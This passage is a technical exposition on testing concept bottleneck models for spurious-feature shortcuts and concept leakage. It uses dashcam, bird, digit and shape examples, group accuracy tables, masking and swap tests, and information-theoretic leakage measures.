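A low concept score doesn't prove that a model relies on a spurious feature either. The score may be low because of the annotations used for scoring, as on the bird data, or those used for training. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues think inaccurate machine labels probably explain the low concept scores of the CBMs trained on them.

A wrong matching can do even more damage. In the shapes example, it would have cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 7%.

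Some concepts are hard to recognise from the available evidence. The extractor limited to 9-pixel patches had a concept accuracy of 76%, because such patches are too small to show many shapes and patterns. It had the lowest concept accuracy of the four patch settings, and its scores also contained the least information about species. An evaluator who chose the extractor with the highest concept accuracy would have picked the one whose scores contained the most species information.

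Reasoning shortcuts lower the concept score even when the model uses no spurious feature. The extractor that reduces digits to odd and even gets 20% of the digits right, although it uses only the digit in the image. Weak concept supervision can have a similar effect. In *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), reducing the weight of the concept loss on a synthetic task lowered agreement with the true concepts to chance, while label accuracy remained nearly perfect.

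An evaluator who suspects a particular feature can narrow down the cause of the errors by comparing error rates on images where the feature agrees with the concept and images where it conflicts. Suppose an extractor for "pedestrian" is 80% accurate and crossings agree with pedestrians in 80% of the images. If the extractor relies only on crossings, all its errors fall on the conflicting images. If the errors come from random annotation mistakes, the error rate should be about 20% in both groups.

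A difference between the groups is still not conclusive, because conflicting images can be harder for other reasons. Pedestrians away from a crossing may be further from the camera or partly hidden by parked cars. Adding or removing the crossing in the same image avoids this problem, because the pedestrian stays the same.

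## Detecting shortcuts by changing the test data

To test for a spurious-feature shortcut across a whole test set, evaluators name a feature the extractor might be using, collect images where that feature conflicts with the concept, and check whether the concept scores fall.

### Scores by group

The evaluator needs labels for the concept and for the suspected feature. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a spurious feature and a label. If the concept replaces the label, the dashcam images fall into four groups: pedestrian and crossing, pedestrian only, crossing only, and neither. The worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. The 25.8% that Enouen and Galhotra reported for Waterbirds was a worst-group accuracy for labels rather than concepts.

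The crossing detector was 95% accurate because crossings and pedestrians agreed in 95% of the images. The evaluator can now change that agreement rate. At 50%, a crossing provides no information about pedestrians, and at 5% the original correlation is reversed. The table assumes that half the images contain a pedestrian and that the conflicting images are split evenly between the two kinds:

| Extractor | 95% agreement | 50% agreement | 5% agreement | Worst group |
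|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects crossings | 95% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Detects pedestrians, with 5% errors | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Uses both (98% right on agreeing images, 60% on conflicting ones) | 96% | 79% | 62% | 60% |
| Outputs "pedestrian" if it detects either | 97.5% | 75% | 52.5% | 0% |

Each row follows from one formula. If a is the agreement rate,

accuracy = a × (accuracy on agreeing images) + (1 − a) × (accuracy on conflicting images).

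The group scores are therefore enough to calculate the accuracy at any agreement rate, as long as the images within each group stay similar.

The last extractor in the table shows why the two kinds of conflicting image need separate scores. It finds every pedestrian but also reports one at every empty crossing, so its accuracy on conflicting images is 50%. An extractor that requires both a pedestrian and a crossing would also score 50%, but it would miss every pedestrian away from a crossing, which is much more dangerous.

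Accuracy is the right score within a group because all the images have the same true state, so F1 can't reflect false alarms. F1 is still useful for a whole test set, but it depends on how common the concept is, so the share of images with pedestrians should stay the same when the agreement rate changes.

Small groups make the worst-group score look too low, because it is the minimum of several noisy estimates. An extractor that is 90% accurate in all four groups would have an average worst-group accuracy of about 84% if each group had only 25 images.

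Measuring accuracy separately for each group can also show that an apparent fix has only shifted errors from one group to others. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* deleted the background concepts from a trained Waterbirds model. Accuracy rose by 40 points on landbirds over water, but fell by 23 points on waterbirds over land and by 53 points on waterbirds over water. The model had mostly become more likely to predict "landbird". Retraining it on bird concepts alone worked better, raising accuracy in the weakest groups by 6 to 10 points.

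### Keep the matching fixed

If the concepts have no names, the evaluator must match them on data that resemble the training data and keep that matching for every other test set. Suppose the crossing detector has two unnamed states, A when it detects a crossing and B when it doesn't. On ordinary images, matching names A "pedestrian" and B "no pedestrian". On the reversed images, a new matching would swap the two names, because most images with a crossing now have no pedestrian:

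| Agreement rate | Accuracy with the original matching | Accuracy after matching again |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 50% | 50% | about 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |

Refitting the matching on the changed test data gives the most serious failure in the table an excellent score. Bortolotti and colleagues fitted their matching on the test data, which does little harm when the test data resemble the training data but would completely hide a reversed correlation.

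Computing a new matching on the changed test set also hides a shortcut when there are more than two states, if the set reassigns the spurious feature consistently. Suppose every circle had a blue background in training and every square a green one. If the test set swaps the two colours, a new matching swaps the two names, and a model that uses only the background still appears accurate. Retraining a probe on the reversed data also hides the shortcut, as does reversing the order of the scores to turn an AUC of 0.05 into 0.95. The matching, probe, score order and thresholds should therefore all stay fixed when the test data change.

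Test data with no correlation avoid the worst of this problem, because the crossing detector can't score much above 50% under either naming of the states. Matching the states a second time can also help with diagnosis, since a jump in accuracy from 5% to 95% is strong evidence that the extractor consistently follows the spurious feature, though 5% is still the score to report.

### Testing combinations that were missing from training

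Changing the test data can expose a faulty inference layer too. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM on the version of the digit task that leaves out pairs of an even digit followed by an odd one, then tested it on exactly those pairs. They varied two kinds of help: concept labels for the digits, and extra training of the inference layer on true digits with their correct labels. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over five seeds:

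| Concept labels | Training on the true rule | Labels, familiar pairs | Inference layer, familiar pairs | Labels, missing pairs | Inference layer, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| None | Full | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Full | None | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Full | Full | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Without concept labels, the model went from almost perfect to almost always wrong. Guessing would be right about half the time, so a score of 0.01 points to a systematic error. The error fits the subtraction shortcut, which gives −1 for every missing pair. Because −1 is closer to "even" (0) than to "odd" (1), the shortcut would lead the model to answer "even" when the correct answer is always "odd".

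Training on the true rule didn't help by itself. Addition gives the same sum in either order, so a model with one shared extractor and the correct rule for all pairs would give the same answer for a 2 followed by a 7 as for a 7 followed by a 2. This model got one order right and the other wrong, so its inference layer can't have learned the rule for the missing order. The layer's low F1 on familiar pairs may partly come from the matching. Training on the true rule gives each state a name, but the evaluation renames the states to fit an extractor that has merged most of them.

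When the model had full concept labels but no training on the rule, label F1 on the missing pairs was only 0.40, even though the extractor should have recognised the digits. A concept score could not reveal this failure because it arose in the inference layer, which had never received those combinations. Only the model with both concept labels and training on the rule reached 0.97. Its inference-layer F1 was only 0.69, with a standard deviation of 0.27, and the researchers conclude that the layer had not fully learned the intended rule.

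Every missing pair has an odd sum, so the test set contains only one true label. With scikit-learn's default macro-F1, a single wrong answer would lower the score to 0.5 or below, so the F1 of 0.97 must use another kind of average. Depending on the average, an F1 of 0.40 means the model got roughly 25% to 40% of the missing pairs right.

### Changing the traffic rules

A test can also keep the concepts and change the rule that uses them. In rsbench, Bortolotti and colleagues ran the ambulance scenario on the synthetic driving task, with an added "emergency" variable that lets the vehicle cross red lights when it is true. This should expose models that label pedestrians as red lights. The table gives average F1 scores over ten seeds:

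| Model | Concept F1, usual data | Label F1, usual rules | Label F1, emergency rules | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| LTN | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| CBM, some concept labels | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Ordinary network | 0.44 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CLIP features | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

All five models got worse, but concept F1 did not predict by how much. The network with CLIP features had the lowest concept F1 and the smallest drop, while the CBM had the highest concept F1 and lost 15 points.

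The drop is easiest to interpret for DPL and LTN, because an evaluator can replace their rule without changing the extractor. An ordinary network has no separate rule to replace. It could recognise red lights perfectly and still stop at them in an emergency, so a drop doesn't clearly show that its concepts are bad.

A new rule also reveals only those concept confusions that affect its decisions. If pedestrians and cyclists both count as obstacles in an emergency, a model can confuse the two and pass the test. So evaluators still need concept scores on the new images, preferably a separate score for each concept.

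### Birds with one changed attribute

On the bird data, a model can infer every attribute from the species, and no ordinary photograph shows a blue jay with a yellow crown. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to create such birds. The benchmark has 38,400 images of 33 species, and each image shows a bird with one attribute replaced.

Asking the image generator for "a blue jay with a yellow crown" often produced a normal blue jay. The researchers therefore generated two images in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that the generator could more easily give a yellow crown. The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the researchers averaged the two noise predictions where they were similar and kept them separate where they differed. They loosened this link towards the end and discarded the second image.

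The researchers made 500 images for each pairing of species and attribute. A vision-language model checked whether the new attribute was visible, and they kept the 50 images about which it was most confident. Human annotators then checked samples, and the researchers removed attributes and pairings that failed. In the final set, the annotators judged 98.9% of the attribute labels correct.

The researchers tested models trained on the ordinary bird data. The rightmost column is 100% minus their published score for leaving out the removed attribute:

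| Model and training labels | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Reports the new attribute | Reports the removed attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, parts trained separately, class-level | 95.9% | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| CBM, parts trained together, class-level | 96.1% | 34.3% | 46.0% |
| CBM, parts trained separately, per-image | 81.6% | 32.8% | 26.4% |
| CBM, parts trained together, per-image | 83.4% | 27.1% | 32.9% |
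| CBM with a separate network for each concept | 78.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| CEM | 77.9% | 45.7% | 12.8% |
| Humans | 79.4% | 94.0% | 3.2% |

Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from a coin toss. But a model that rarely answers "present" can score below 50% even if it responds to the change. The difference between the two columns is more informative, because a model that answered at random would report the new and the removed attribute about equally often, however rarely it answered "present". The CEM reports the new attribute more often than the removed one, so it does respond to the change, although it misses more than half of the new attributes. The two CBMs trained on class-level labels report the removed attribute more often than the new one, as they would if they identified the species and looked up its usual attributes.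 The model with separate networks almost never reports either, so its perfect record on removed attributes doesn't show that it detected their removal.

Vision-language models had similar trouble. They had to choose one attribute from a group, such as crown colours, or "none". The best model, EVA-CLIP, chose the new attribute in 46.8% of images, compared with 9.3% for random guessing and 92.4% for humans. All the models chose the removed attribute about two to three times as often as random guessing would.

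Some of the models' errors could come from the artificial look of the images. To guard against this, the researchers used only species that a classifier trained on real photographs had recognised in all 20 generated images. Scoring the concepts on generated birds with no changed attribute would directly measure the effect of the artificial look.

Restricting the input to each part of an extractor seems to help, but not enough. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested models that predict attributes from crops around separate body parts. Their predictions followed the substitution more often than those of a version that processed the parts jointly, but less often than those of APN-lite, a comparison model. Splitting the head into five smaller regions raised the rate for head attributes from 33% to 42%, but the corresponding rate on real images stayed at 6%.

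### Covering part of the image

Masking requires the location of each concept but no new images. The evaluator compares the effect of covering the relevant region with the effect of covering an unrelated one, as in the CUB audit's blurring test. If the extractor uses the right evidence, its prediction should change a lot when the relevant region is covered and hardly at all when the unrelated one is.

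Raman and colleagues applied this test to their simple shapes, the bird data and COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. For birds, they blacked out a circle around the body part with a radius of 30% of the image width, leaving out any pixels closer to another part. Besides ordinary CBMs, they tested CEMs, LF-CBM and ProbCBM, which represents its uncertainty about each concept. The numbers are average changes in the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 1:

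| Data | Model | Relevant region covered | Unrelated region covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Shapes | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |
| Birds | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | LF-CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Everyday scenes | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Everyday scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
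| Everyday scenes | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On the bird images, it made almost no difference which part the researchers covered. In one example, a model predicted the same tail colour after they covered the tail. This agrees with the audit's result for the CEM.

On the shapes, the ordinary CBM passes this masking test easily, but deliberately chosen changes outside the relevant region could move its scores by the full range from 0 to 1. A model can ignore a plain black patch and still be vulnerable to a pattern designed to mislead it. The CEM and ProbCBM were less vulnerable to designed patterns, but almost as sensitive to a mask over the wrong shape as to one over the right shape. Raman and colleagues recommend such models partly for their better locality, but in the masking test on shapes, these models were less local than the ordinary CBM.

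They also compared unaltered images that share the true value of one concept but differ in others, and recorded the largest difference in that concept's score. Training on more combinations of concepts made this difference smaller. With half of the available combinations, the difference was 0.06 for scenes of eight shapes and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes. This supports reducing shortcuts by collecting training images in which the concepts vary independently.

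### What masking distorts

A black patch is unlike anything in the training data, so it can lower many scores at once, whatever it covers. The unrelated mask is therefore an essential control. Raman and colleagues got similar results when they used the average pixel value instead of black, but a patch of any uniform colour still has an artificial edge. Its shape and position can also reveal what is underneath, as when a patch shaped like a pedestrian suggests a pedestrian.

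The correct output for a masked image is also often unclear. If a patch hides a bird's tail, the right answer could be "black tail", "no black tail" or neither. Class-level labels, which are assigned by species, reward the model for inferring the tail colour from the species. A stable score then shows that the model can infer the colour from other evidence, but not that it ignores the tail when the tail is visible.

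Covering one source of evidence may not reveal a shortcut if another is enough to produce the same output. For example, if an extractor outputs "pedestrian" when it detects either a pedestrian or a crossing, covering only one of them doesn't change the output for an image that contains both. The evaluator has to cover each separately and then both together, or use images that contain only one.

A large change can also look small when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is about a tenth the size of a fall from 0.6 to 0.5, but in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), it is nearly six times as large (2.3 against 0.4). Log-odds are therefore better for comparing models, especially when one is much more confident than another.

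Replacing a region with a realistic alternative avoids some of these problems. If an edit turns a blue jay's crown yellow, the correct label for "yellow crown" is clear. But the edit must leave the rest of the image unchanged, and checking that takes much more work than drawing a black circle.

### When a bottleneck helps

A bottleneck can also make a model less dependent on a spurious feature. Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In training, each species had its own kind of background, such as a forest path. At test time, they reassigned the backgrounds, so a species from the forest path might appear in a coffee shop.

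The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% to 49.6% for the CBMs. Koh and colleagues explain the difference by the attributes that species share. Each species always appeared against the same kind of background in training, but because many species have black wings, black wings appeared against many backgrounds, and no one background reliably predicted them.

The CBMs still misclassified nearly half the birds, even though their concept error was only about 7%, compared with 3% on the original photographs. A modest rise in concept error can therefore accompany a very large rise in label error. The researchers warn that the benefit depends on the chosen concepts and on what changes in the test data. Their CBMs also learned from concept labels. A model that learns from species labels alone could use backgrounds as concepts, because nothing ties its concepts to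 attributes that many species share.

In 2022, Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, in *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts*, tested a different spurious feature, the amount of noise in a photograph. They made noise levels depend on the bird's attributes, and so on its species, then tested the models with and without this connection:

| Model | Species accuracy, connection present | Species accuracy, connection removed |
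|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| CBM | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Network using concepts and image features | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| Same, with a penalty on image features | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| CBM with a second network for the remaining error | 75.6% | 76.0% |

The CBM was stable but less accurate on the biased data because its list of concepts left out useful information. The last two models, which the researchers proposed, add that information back while being discouraged from using the noise.

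Part of the CBM's stability came from training its concept extractor on images in which noise did not depend on species. When Wang and colleagues trained the extractor on biased images instead, their methods still did better than the others until the bias reached its maximum. On chest x-rays, they made patients' sex a misleading cue for fluid in the lungs and varied its correlation with the diagnosis from −1 to 1 in the test data. Every method got much worse when the correlation reversed, though the one with the penalty remained the best.

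*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) separates the model's two parts, the extractor and the inference layer, more clearly. All odd digits were green in its training data, and all even digits were green in its test data. Every model's extractor failed, including the one in the paper's own CBM. But when the researchers replaced the predicted digit with the true one, their model's accuracy at telling odd from even rose to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model. They had designed its inference layer to keep colour from influencing the answer. This protected the last step, but it couldn't repair an extractor that had confused colour with the digit.

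### Features that nobody suspected

All these tests require someone to first think of a feature the extractor might be using as a shortcut. Suppose an evaluator tests a "pedestrian" extractor on all four combinations of pedestrians and crossings, and it is 95% accurate on each. The extractor could be detecting pedestrians, or it could be detecting a faint smear left by one model of dashcam, if taxis in busy city centres use that model. If the smear agrees with pedestrians in 95% of the images in every group, an extractor that detects the smear gets the same four scores as a real pedestrian detector.

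Wang and colleagues' remedy has the same problem. It assumes that the concepts don't change with the spurious feature, and that the feature adds no information about the label once the concepts are known. They acknowledge that nobody can test either assumption without knowing what the feature is.

Images from a new source can help detect shortcuts, because they may break correlations that nobody has listed. If the extractor's accuracy fell in a city where taxis use another camera, the evaluator would know something was wrong, but not whether the cause was the smear, the weather or the width of the streets. If the new city's taxis used the same camera, the accuracy might not fall.

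## Detecting shortcuts by examining and comparing models

Evaluators can also look for shortcuts in the trained models, without first thinking of a feature to test. They can swap parts between models, check whether separately trained models agree, measure what information the concept scores contain, and examine the weights of the inference layer.

### Swapping parts between models

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez propose a swap test in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They train several CBMs on the same data with different random seeds, then connect one model's concept extractor to another's inference layer. If g_b is the extractor of model b and f_a is the inference layer of model a,

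swap drop = accuracy of f_a(g_a(x)) − accuracy of f_a(g_b(x)).

If the concepts mean the same thing in both models, swapping their concept extractors should reduce task accuracy only slightly. Accuracy should fall much more if each extractor encodes information in a way that only its own inference layer can interpret. The test requires task labels but no concept labels.

On the bird data, the researchers trained five CBMs with full concept labels. With their original parts, the models identified 70.7% of species on average, and the 20 swapped pairs identified 70.2%. One extractor was weaker than the others and scored about 67% with every inference layer, including its own. Substituting it for another model's extractor lowered that model's accuracy by up to five points, so an evaluator should compare a swapped pair with both of the original models before attributing a drop in accuracy to a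 mismatch.

The researchers also made simple images of one shape, varying its form, colour, size and position. They described each image with ten yes-or-no concepts and trained models to sort the images into five classes by form and colour. They then reduced λ, the weight of the concept loss:

| λ | Label accuracy, original pairs | Label accuracy, swapped pairs | Agreement with true concepts | Inference layer's accuracy on true concepts |
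|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 33.8% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 23.3% |

With weak concept supervision, the original models still got nearly every label right, but the swapped models did about as well as random guessing among five classes. Concept agreement was even lower than it looks, because exactly four of the ten concepts are present in every image and always answering "absent" would score 60%.

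Training one extractor with five inference layers at once made it harder for the extractor to learn a code that only one layer could use. At λ = 0.1, this raised swapped accuracy from 26% to 49%, but agreement with the true concepts rose only from 57% to 62%.

### Why a swap can mislead

Two good models can fail the swap test because they encode their states differently. For example, a model can solve the two-bit sum task either by adding the bits or by swapping 0 and 1 and subtracting the new sum from 2. Combining the extractor from one kind of model with the inference layer from the other gives the wrong sum for two of the four possible inputs.

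Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did not match the concepts before swapping. They attribute the wide spread in swapped accuracies (a standard deviation of about 24 points) to each seed learning its own permutation of the concepts, so that a few pairs fit by chance. A permutation is an error in their experiment because the concept labels specified which concept each output should represent. It may be harmless if the models learned from task labels alone.

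To avoid this false alarm, the evaluator can match the two models' states to each other before swapping. They can do this without concept labels by running both extractors on the same images, counting how often each pair of states occurs together, and choosing the best one-to-one matching.

After matching, a swap that works much better in one direction than the other suggests that one model distinguishes fewer states. Suppose that in the digit task, model A has reduced the digits to odd and even, while model B recognises all ten and has learned the true rule. A's extractor works perfectly with B's inference layer, because B's layer can handle any pair of digits. In the reverse swap, B's extractor outputs ten states, but A's layer has only learned what to do with two of them. If it gets the unfamiliar pairs right half the time, it gets about 52% of all labels right.

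Two models pass in both directions if they have merged the digits in the same way, or if both output "pedestrian" when they detect a zebra crossing. The bird models may be a real example of a shared shortcut. Their inference layers identified 99.5% of species from the true attributes, which is plausible only with the class-level labels. All five extractors could therefore have recognised the species and output its attributes, and the models' parts would still have been interchangeable.

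The five extractors also started from the same network pretrained on ImageNet. Models with a common starting point may encode extra information in similar ways, in which case swapping would not disturb it. Using a different pretrained network for each model makes the test stricter.

For models with a fixed rule, the test has no value at all. Their inference layers are identical, so exchanging them changes nothing.

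### Disagreement between models

An evaluator can also train several models and compare their concept predictions on the same images. Suppose a rule fixes the names of the concepts, and two models get every label right. If one predicts that an object in a dashcam image is a pedestrian and the other predicts that it is a red light, the evaluator can tell without concept labels that at least one is wrong. Marconato and colleagues add that if a task allows no reasoning shortcuts, all models that fit the labels as well as possible must agree on the concepts.

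A common measure of disagreement uses entropy, which is highest when a prediction is most uncertain. For a yes-or-no concept with probability p, the entropy is H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). With several models,

disagreement = H(average of the models' probabilities) − average of the models' entropies.

For example, for one photograph of a groove-billed ani, the five bird extractors from the swap test gave "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average is 0.52, which has an entropy of 0.69. The individual entropies average only 0.22, because most of the extractors were confident. The disagreement is the difference, 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.69. The inference layer then misidentified the bird as a shiny cowbird. Across the test set, when the models disagreed more about a photograph's concepts, they also disagreed more about the species and were wrong more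 often.

Marconato and colleagues suggest using only the entropy of the averaged prediction. This entropy is also high when every model is unsure in the same way, for example when each gives a 7 equal probabilities of being a 1 or a 3. It is therefore useful for finding concepts that the labels don't determine, but it doesn't show whether the models disagree.

Ordinary training may not produce enough variety for the comparison to work. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) describes a method that trains the members of an ensemble to fit the labels while disagreeing about the concepts. If the labels allow several solutions, the members should find different ones, and their average should be uncertain about exactly the concepts that the labels don't determine. The researchers measured success by calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and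 its accuracy. For DPL, the neuro-symbolic model with the true rule, three calibration errors fell from between 0.69 and 0.92 to just under 0.4, while label accuracy stayed the same. Ensembles not trained to disagree did worse overall.

The disagreement also indicates which concepts are most worth labelling. DPL's concept accuracy rose faster when the researchers chose what to label by the ensemble's uncertainty than when they chose by a single model's uncertainty or at random.

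Agreement between models is much weaker evidence. In the rsbench task with four binary digits, eight solutions fit the labels. If training reached them equally often, five models would all find the same one only about once in 4,000 times. But if training reached one wrong solution in 90% of runs, all five would agree on it 59% of the time. Training also seems to usually reach the same wrong solution on the parity task. The DSL models of Bortolotti and colleagues used two states with almost no variation between seeds, so after matching they would agree almost completely, despite a concept accuracy of 20%.

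Spurious features cause the same problem. If crossings and pedestrians always appear together in the training data, every member of an ensemble can learn to detect crossings instead of pedestrians, and the members would then also agree on any test image with an empty crossing.

Models can also disagree when none of them has learned a shortcut. Unnamed states have to be matched between models before they are compared, and blurred or dark images can cause disagreement among models that have learned the right concepts. Models that haven't learned the task should be left out, because their disagreement is weak evidence of shortcuts.

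### Measuring impurity

Comparing models can miss information hidden in every model's concept scores. Leakage measures test for it by comparing the scores with the true concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the oracle impurity score (OIS) in 2023. As in their matching method, they train small networks to predict each true concept from each of the model's scores. The AUCs form a table π(ĉ, c), with one row for each predicted concept and one column for each true one. They make a second table, π(c, c), by using the true concepts as the input. With k concepts,

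OIS = (2 / k) × ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖,

where the vertical bars mean squaring all the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. A score of 0 means that each output predicts the true concepts exactly as well as its own true concept does.

Suppose two yes-or-no concepts are independent, so each true concept predicts itself perfectly (AUC 1) and the other at chance level (0.5). Suppose also that the model's score for each concept predicts that concept perfectly but predicts the other with an AUC of 0.7. Two of the four differences are then 0.2 and the other two are 0, so the OIS is √(0.04 + 0.04), or about 0.28.

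The niche impurity score (NIS) looks for information spread over several outputs. For each true concept, the evaluator removes every output whose correlation with it is above a threshold β, and measures the AUC of predicting the concept from the remaining outputs. Then

NIS = the average of this AUC over all concepts and over all thresholds β from 0 to 1.

If the concepts are independent and nothing leaks, the remaining outputs should predict the concept no better than chance, an AUC of 0.5. But this holds only if the threshold removes the concept's own output. If that output has a correlation of only 0.8 with the concept, any threshold above 0.8 leaves it in, and the AUC is high even though nothing has leaked.

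The researchers tested the OIS and NIS on their artificial example, in which each concept's score secretly encodes the other four concepts. The OIS rose from 0.05 with clean scores to 0.23, but the NIS rose only from 0.66 to 0.72.

They also showed that impurity can reveal a spurious feature when concept accuracy does not. In a dataset of simple shapes, they gave 75% of the training images a background colour that depended on the class. A CBM trained on these images predicted the concepts about as well as a CBM trained on the original images, even when the test images had no coloured backgrounds. But it predicted the labels much less accurately, although the concepts fully determine them. Its impurity scores, OIS and NIS, were also higher. The researchers suspect that its concept scores encoded the background colour alongside the concepts, and that the inference layer relied on it.

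### Measuring leakage with information theory

In 2025, two teams proposed measures based on mutual information, written I(a; b). Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the concepts-task leakage of concept i as

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where ĉ_i is the model's score, c_i is the true concept, y is the label and H(y) is the label's entropy. Suppose the label is a yes-or-no answer that is evenly split, so its entropy is 1 bit. If the true concept provides 0.2 bits of information about the label and the model's score provides 0.5 bits, the leakage is 0.3.

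Their interconcept leakage (ICL) does the same for two concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) × H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) × H(c_j))).

It is positive if two of the model's scores are more closely related than the true concepts are. The researchers average both measures over all concepts.

To check their measures, the researchers looked for pairs of models with nearly the same concept accuracy but different behaviour. On one set of rendered 3D shapes, two CBMs had a concept accuracy of 100%. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model's inference layer did as well as a layer trained on the true concepts, but the other model's was 67 points less accurate. CTL and ICL identified the leakier model in this pair and in two others, while the OIS varied too much between repeated measurements to do so.

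Across eight dataset settings, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from −0.06 to 0.82 for the OIS. Both correlations were weakest on photographs of skin lesions, where even CTL explained only about a quarter of the variation. The loss of accuracy is also an imperfect standard because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a model can leak and still respond well to corrections.

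They also criticise the OIS for being well above zero in "hard" CBMs, which they treat as free of leakage by definition. The extractors in these models are trained separately and pass on only yes-or-no answers. But Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite evidence from Mahinpei and colleagues that even yes-or-no concepts leak a little. This is possible because an extractor's mistakes can carry information. If it wrongly reports pedestrians only at crossings, each false alarm also indicates a crossing.

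CTL examines one concept at a time, so it can miss label information that is only visible when several scores are combined. Makonnen and colleagues measure all the concepts together:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the information that the model's scores add about the label once all the true concepts are known. It can be estimated by training two classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concepts alone and the other from the true concepts and the model's scores together. The leakage is the difference between their average log losses, a standard measure of prediction error. This estimate is unreliable unless both classifiers produce well-calibrated probabilities.

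The researchers tested the measure on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates generally fell as the true leakage fell, most reliably with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Some estimates were negative, though the true quantity cannot be, so small values from small datasets are not meaningful.

### What leakage measures miss

Both teams' measures can be zero for a model whose concepts are completely wrong. In the digit task, the true digits already determine whether the sum is odd, so no extractor can add information about it, and Makonnen and colleagues' leakage measure is zero for every extractor. CTL is also zero for the parity extractor, because neither a single digit nor its parity provides information about whether the sum of two random digits is odd.

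The bird data has the same problem if the evaluator uses class-level labels. Those labels identify the species almost perfectly, so the model's scores can add almost no information about it.

The OIS does respond to the parity extractor. A network given only whether a digit is odd can predict whether it is a 7 with an AUC of 0.78 instead of 1, which leads to an OIS of about 0.31, even though no information has leaked. The OIS measures any difference from the true concepts, so it cannot distinguish a score that contains too much information from one that contains too little.

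Annotation errors can make an accurate model appear to leak. Suppose annotators miss 10% of pedestrians and an extractor finds them all. The extractor's scores then contain more information about whether the car should stop than the annotators' labels do, and the leakage measure counts this extra information as leakage. Evaluators should estimate the annotators' error rate before they interpret a small positive leakage value.

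### Is leakage always harmful?

Parisini and colleagues consider leakage dangerous because it undermines supervision and correction. They give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsies, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also unknowingly changes the model's information about spread.

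Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that this can happen but considers some leakage necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. He calls leakage "benign" if it meets two conditions:

- The extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out.
- Each concept has its own part of the representation, so a correction changes that part and leaves the extra information alone.

He tested this on the bird data with only 22 of the 112 attributes. One model was a CBM whose extractor and inference layer were trained separately, which leaves little room for leakage. The other was a hybrid CBM with 500 extra unnamed outputs. During training, he added a penalty for wrong labels when all 22 predicted concepts had been replaced with their true values. The two models recognised the attributes about equally well, with an AUC of 94%, but the hybrid identified the species correctly 73.3% of the time and the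 other model only 47.6%. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid's predictions.

He compared the five largest weights for each species to see whether the hybrid used the concepts in the same way. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two copies of the separately trained CBM with different seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid without the extra penalty shared only 2.0.

This is good evidence that a model can leak and still respond sensibly to corrections, but weaker evidence that people can understand the model's decisions. The five largest weights give little information about the other outputs, and hundreds of small weights can add up to a large effect. The unnamed outputs must account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy, but a user who reads the 22 concepts can't tell what those outputs represent. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't fully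 explain the species either, and is less accurate.

The two sides also disagree about terms. Makonnen and colleagues call leakage a form of shortcut learning. Espinosa Zarlenga wants to distinguish the two, though he doesn't dispute that leaked information may come from spurious features. A leakage score alone can't be used to tell whether it does. An extra output might encode the shape of a bird's feet or the water behind it, and only a test that separates the two, such as changing the background, would reveal which.

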